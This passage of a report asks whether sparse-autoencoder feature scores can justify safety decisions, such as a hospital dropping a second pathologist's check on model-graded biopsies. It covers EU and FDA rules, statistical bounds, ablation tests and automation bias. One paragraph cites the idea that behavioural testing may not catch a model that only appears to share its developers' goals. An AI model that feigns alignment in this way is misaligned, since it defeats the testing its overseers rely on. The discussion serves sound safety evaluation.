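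A made-up example shows why trust ratings can hide this problem. Suppose a model grades 100 biopsies and gets 80 right. Without feature maps, a pathologist accepts 70 of the right grades and 10 of the wrong ones. With the maps, the pathologist accepts 78 right and 18 wrong. The pathologist now accepts 96 grades instead of 80 and would probably report more trust in a survey, but catches 2 of the 20 errors instead of 10.

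HIVE tested lay people on general image classifiers, with explanations that weren't SAE features. Doctors might do better, because they can check a named structure against the tissue. The pattern 5 maps offer a way to do this, since a map that disagrees with the grade is a reason to look again. But a convincing map beside a wrong grade could just as easily reassure a doctor who would otherwise have doubted it. Finding out which happens more often would require an experiment that includes wrong grades.

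## What a score must show before a safety decision rests on it

Safety decisions include whether a pathologist should accept a model's grade, whether a regulator should approve the grading system, and whether a carmaker should release a driving planner. The EU and the US both have rules or guidance on how transparent such systems should be, but these concern what users can do with a system's output, which feature scores don't measure.

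### What the rules ask for

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to make them transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. They must also describe any ability to provide information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable".

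The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

Neither article mentions features inside a network or sets a minimum interpretability score, so the Act doesn't require feature-level interpretability, though it doesn't exclude it. Article 14 gives the available "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what to take into account, and a display of features could be such a tool if it helped people interpret the output. Recital 72, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, goes further, saying that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. But recitals explain a law's purpose and don't create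 duties.

Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to medical devices that need a third-party assessment. A device already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also relax the two articles for products covered by product-specific safety laws that offer equivalent protection.

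Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard has appeared, and it covers quality management, so no harmonised standard yet defines what counts as "sufficiently transparent".

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) recommendations for AI-enabled medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), are a non-binding draft. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FDA considers explainability important for showing that a device is safe and effective, and wants people to understand the device's architecture and logic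 as well as its output. This concerns the model's internals more directly than the EU's articles do. The recommended documents, as listed in FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), include a device description, a risk assessment and labeling, with appendices on transparency design, performance validation and usability. A manufacturer could add feature-level evidence, but the draft can't require it.

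For cars, the AI Act leaves most requirements to the EU's vehicle laws, which are supposed to adopt equivalents of Articles 8 to 15 later. Engineers can also use two international documents. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities fall short, as when a camera system misreads an unusual scene. Engineers who follow it look for hazardous scenarios, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and try to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, and developers who follow it support a safety argument with evidence. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them, so neither can by itself oblige a carmaker to explain a model's features.

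Features could still help engineers find unknown hazards. For example, Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that a planner associates queues of cars with traffic lights, and engineers could build a test scenario around that suspicion. The feature would only help them choose what to test, and the evidence for safety would come from the planner's behaviour in that scenario.

### A decision to test the requirements on

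If a safety decision rests on an interpretability score, the claims behind that score must at least be reproducible and falsifiable. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability research to meet this standard.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to grade biopsies, and a second pathologist checks every grade. The hospital wants to drop that check whenever the three features that mattered most for a grade look medically sensible. The features come from an SAE that has 7,680 of them, and the display shows a name and example images for each. Before changing its practice, the hospital should decide which test results would make it abandon the plan.

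### The same result on repetition

The hospital should repeat its tests with new pathologists, a retrained SAE and another heatmap method. In Colin and colleagues' study, a new SAE had little effect on the average scores but replaced many individual features, and a new heatmap method shrank the supervised model's lead. A stable average may be enough to compare models, but the hospital relies on particular features.

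A hospital that will only ever use one SAE can reasonably ignore what another would have found if the question is whether pathologists can read the display. Ignoring it is harder to justify if they treat the display as the reason for the grade, because two equally accurate SAEs might give different reasons for the same grade. A suitable test is to show pathologists the same biopsies with features from each SAE. The plan fails if their decisions to accept or reject a grade differ more often between SAEs than between two viewings of the same display.

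A few raters can establish little about one feature. If 8 out of 10 pathologists read a feature correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%.

### A measured chance level and an untrained baseline

Experts may be even better than lay raters at guessing without useful examples, because they know which parts of a biopsy usually matter. The hospital should therefore measure the chance level with its own pathologists by giving some of them example images that carry no information about the feature.

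Suppose participants locate features correctly 80% of the time with the real examples and 70% with the uninformative ones. The standard correction for guessing gives (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 33%, so the real examples provide the answer in only about a third of the cases where guessing would fail.

The hospital should also run the whole procedure on a grading model with random weights, because some scores are nearly the same for trained and untrained SAEs. If pathologists find the random model's features about as clear as the trained model's, clarity is weak evidence of what the trained model has learned.

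### Agreement with the people who will use it

Good scores from crowd workers are only weak evidence that pathologists will understand the features, so the hospital should test pathologists who had no part in naming them. The pathologists should work at their normal pace on biopsies they haven't seen. They would describe each feature before seeing its official name, then mark where they expect it in new images. If their descriptions often differ medically from the official name, that name is unsafe to display, even if it was correct for the original images.

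The pass mark has to allow for disagreement among pathologists. If two of them agree about a structure in 80% of cases, the hospital can't expect 95% agreement with a feature. It could instead require the feature to agree with each pathologist almost as often as the pathologists agree with each other. Manufacturers could include this check in the usability tests they run on the whole device.

### Coverage of rare and poorly understood features

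A feature is misleading here if pathologists confidently give it a meaning that turns out to be wrong on new images. The hospital picks 300 of the 7,680 features at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no misleading ones.

If a share *p* of all features were misleading, the chance of finding none among 300 would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest share that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level makes this chance 5%:

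$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

This is about 1%, or some 77 features. Because the hospital samples from a limited number of features without checking any of them twice, the exact bound is slightly lower, at 74. More checks reduce it as follows:

| Features checked, none misleading | Misleading features that could remain (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 74 |
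| 1,000 | 21 |
| 1,830 | 10 |
| 7,296 | 0 |

At two minutes per feature, 1,830 features would take one pathologist 61 hours. The bounds also assume that the check never misses a misleading feature. If the check caught only 80% of them, the bound for 300 features would rise from about 1% to 1.24%, or about 95 features.

The display shows three features at a time. If 1% of features are misleading and they appear as often as others, about 3% of displays will contain at least one, or 300 out of every 10,000 biopsies.

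A random sample also includes too few rare features to assess them well. If 400 of the features respond to unusual structures, a sample of 300 will include about 16 of them. Finding no misleading features among those 16 only shows that less than about 17% of the 400 are misleading, which could still be nearly 70 features. The hospital should therefore sample rare features and features with low interpretability scores separately, and set a limit for each group.

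A model's average score can't replace these checks. The average is 0.86 if all 7,680 features score 0.86, but also if 7,580 score 0.87 and the other 100 score 0.10. Colin and colleagues report medians, which are even less sensitive to bad features, since every score in the lower half could fall to zero without changing the median.

Their sample can't give a bound for the whole dictionary either. They tested more than 300 features per model, but chose ones that were important for classifying ordinary photographs, so the sample was unlikely to include features for rare things.

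### A proven link between the feature and the output

The three features on the display must influence the grade. To test this, the hospital's engineers would set a feature to zero in biopsies where it is active and add it in biopsies where it is absent. They should write down in advance how each change should affect the grade. As a control, they should do the same with unnamed features that are equally active in the same places. The named features fail the test if they don't change the grade as predicted, or if the controls change it just as much. Of the studies in medicine and driving, Zafeiriou and colleagues' came fairly close to this standard. Motzkus and Bernhard's had no random control and would fail.

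Even a real effect may be too small to explain the grade. Suppose the model's score for a serious pattern falls from 5.0 to 4.4 when engineers remove all three displayed features. Those features account for 12% of the score, and the pathologist can't see what produces the other 88%. Some of that may come from the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so engineers should remove that part too and check whether the grade changes.

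A small change doesn't always mean that the model doesn't use the structure a feature is supposed to detect, because other features may carry the same information, as probably happened in the melanoma classifier. Editing the image, for example by adding or removing that structure, helps to distinguish the two cases.

### A measured effect on the decision

Finally, the hospital needs to know whether seeing the features helps pathologists make better decisions. It could randomly assign biopsies to three groups. In one, a second pathologist checks the grade as before. In another, the first pathologist sees the features and decides whether to accept the grade. The third is the same, except that the features come from a different biopsy. If the mismatched features help as much as the right ones, pathologists probably benefited from looking longer and not from what the features showed.

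Some of the biopsies must have wrong grades, and the hospital should count how many wrong grades the pathologists catch and how many right ones they reject. Including wrong grades also tests for automation bias. The plan fails if pathologists with the display miss more errors than the second check that the display would replace.

Such a study has to be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% of errors caught, at a 5% significance level, it needs about 390 wrong grades in each of the two groups. If the model is wrong about one biopsy in five, that means about 1,950 biopsies per group. Adding wrong grades would reduce the number of biopsies needed, but pathologists who see errors in half of their cases may become more suspicious than they would be in normal work.

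### Should features count as safety evidence at all?

People who think that clinical or road testing should come first would say that if the hospital's last experiment succeeds, it has no reason to run the other tests. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim's exception for systems proven by long use rests on the same reasoning, and the *HIVE* experiments suggest that explanations can even do harm.

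The AI Act's structure gives this view some support. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), human oversight is meant in particular for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and robustness. An explanation that helps with oversight would then add to testing rather than replace it.

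The argument for inspecting features is that a test covers only the cases it contains. If a model misreads a structure that occurs in one biopsy out of 10,000, a test set of 3,000 biopsies has a 74% chance of containing no example of it. Test sets can also share the faults of the training data. If plasters appear mainly beside harmless moles in both the training and test images, a classifier that relies on plasters will still do well on the test.

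In their survey, Barez and colleagues make the related argument that, for AI in general, red-teaming and other safety measures based on behaviour aren't robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. That example doesn't fit a biopsy classifier well, but a classifier can behave differently outside the test set without deceiving anyone. They also say it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are good enough to deal with such failures, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of those methods.

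Rare faults may be hard to find by inspection too. An SAE learns its features from examples, so it may never learn one for a structure that hardly occurs in its training images. Most SAE types similarly missed the rarer directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The hospital can't assume its display will reveal cases missing from its test set.

The melanoma audit is the best example in favour of inspecting units, but it doesn't show that ordinary testing would have missed the fault that inspection found. Researchers found from the names of units that the model depended on plasters and red skin, which accuracy on clean images had not revealed. But they had put plasters on their list of descriptions before looking at the units, and someone with the same suspicion could have pasted plasters onto test images straight away.

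Much of the disagreement depends on what the evidence is for. If a feature suggests a fault, engineers can check it with an ordinary test without understanding the other 7,679 features, and a false alarm takes some of their time. The hospital instead wants to use features to justify dropping a check because nothing looks wrong. For that it needs all of the evidence above, and coverage is probably the hardest part to obtain. Feature-level evidence can therefore justify adding a test or delaying a release long before it can justify removing a safeguard.

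Researchers could test whether inspecting a vision model's features is worth the time and money. They would plant known faults in several models, some common and some rare, and give two teams the same time and budget to find them. One team could only test the models on images, while the other could also inspect their features. If the second team found no more faults than the first, developers would do better to spend the money on more test images.
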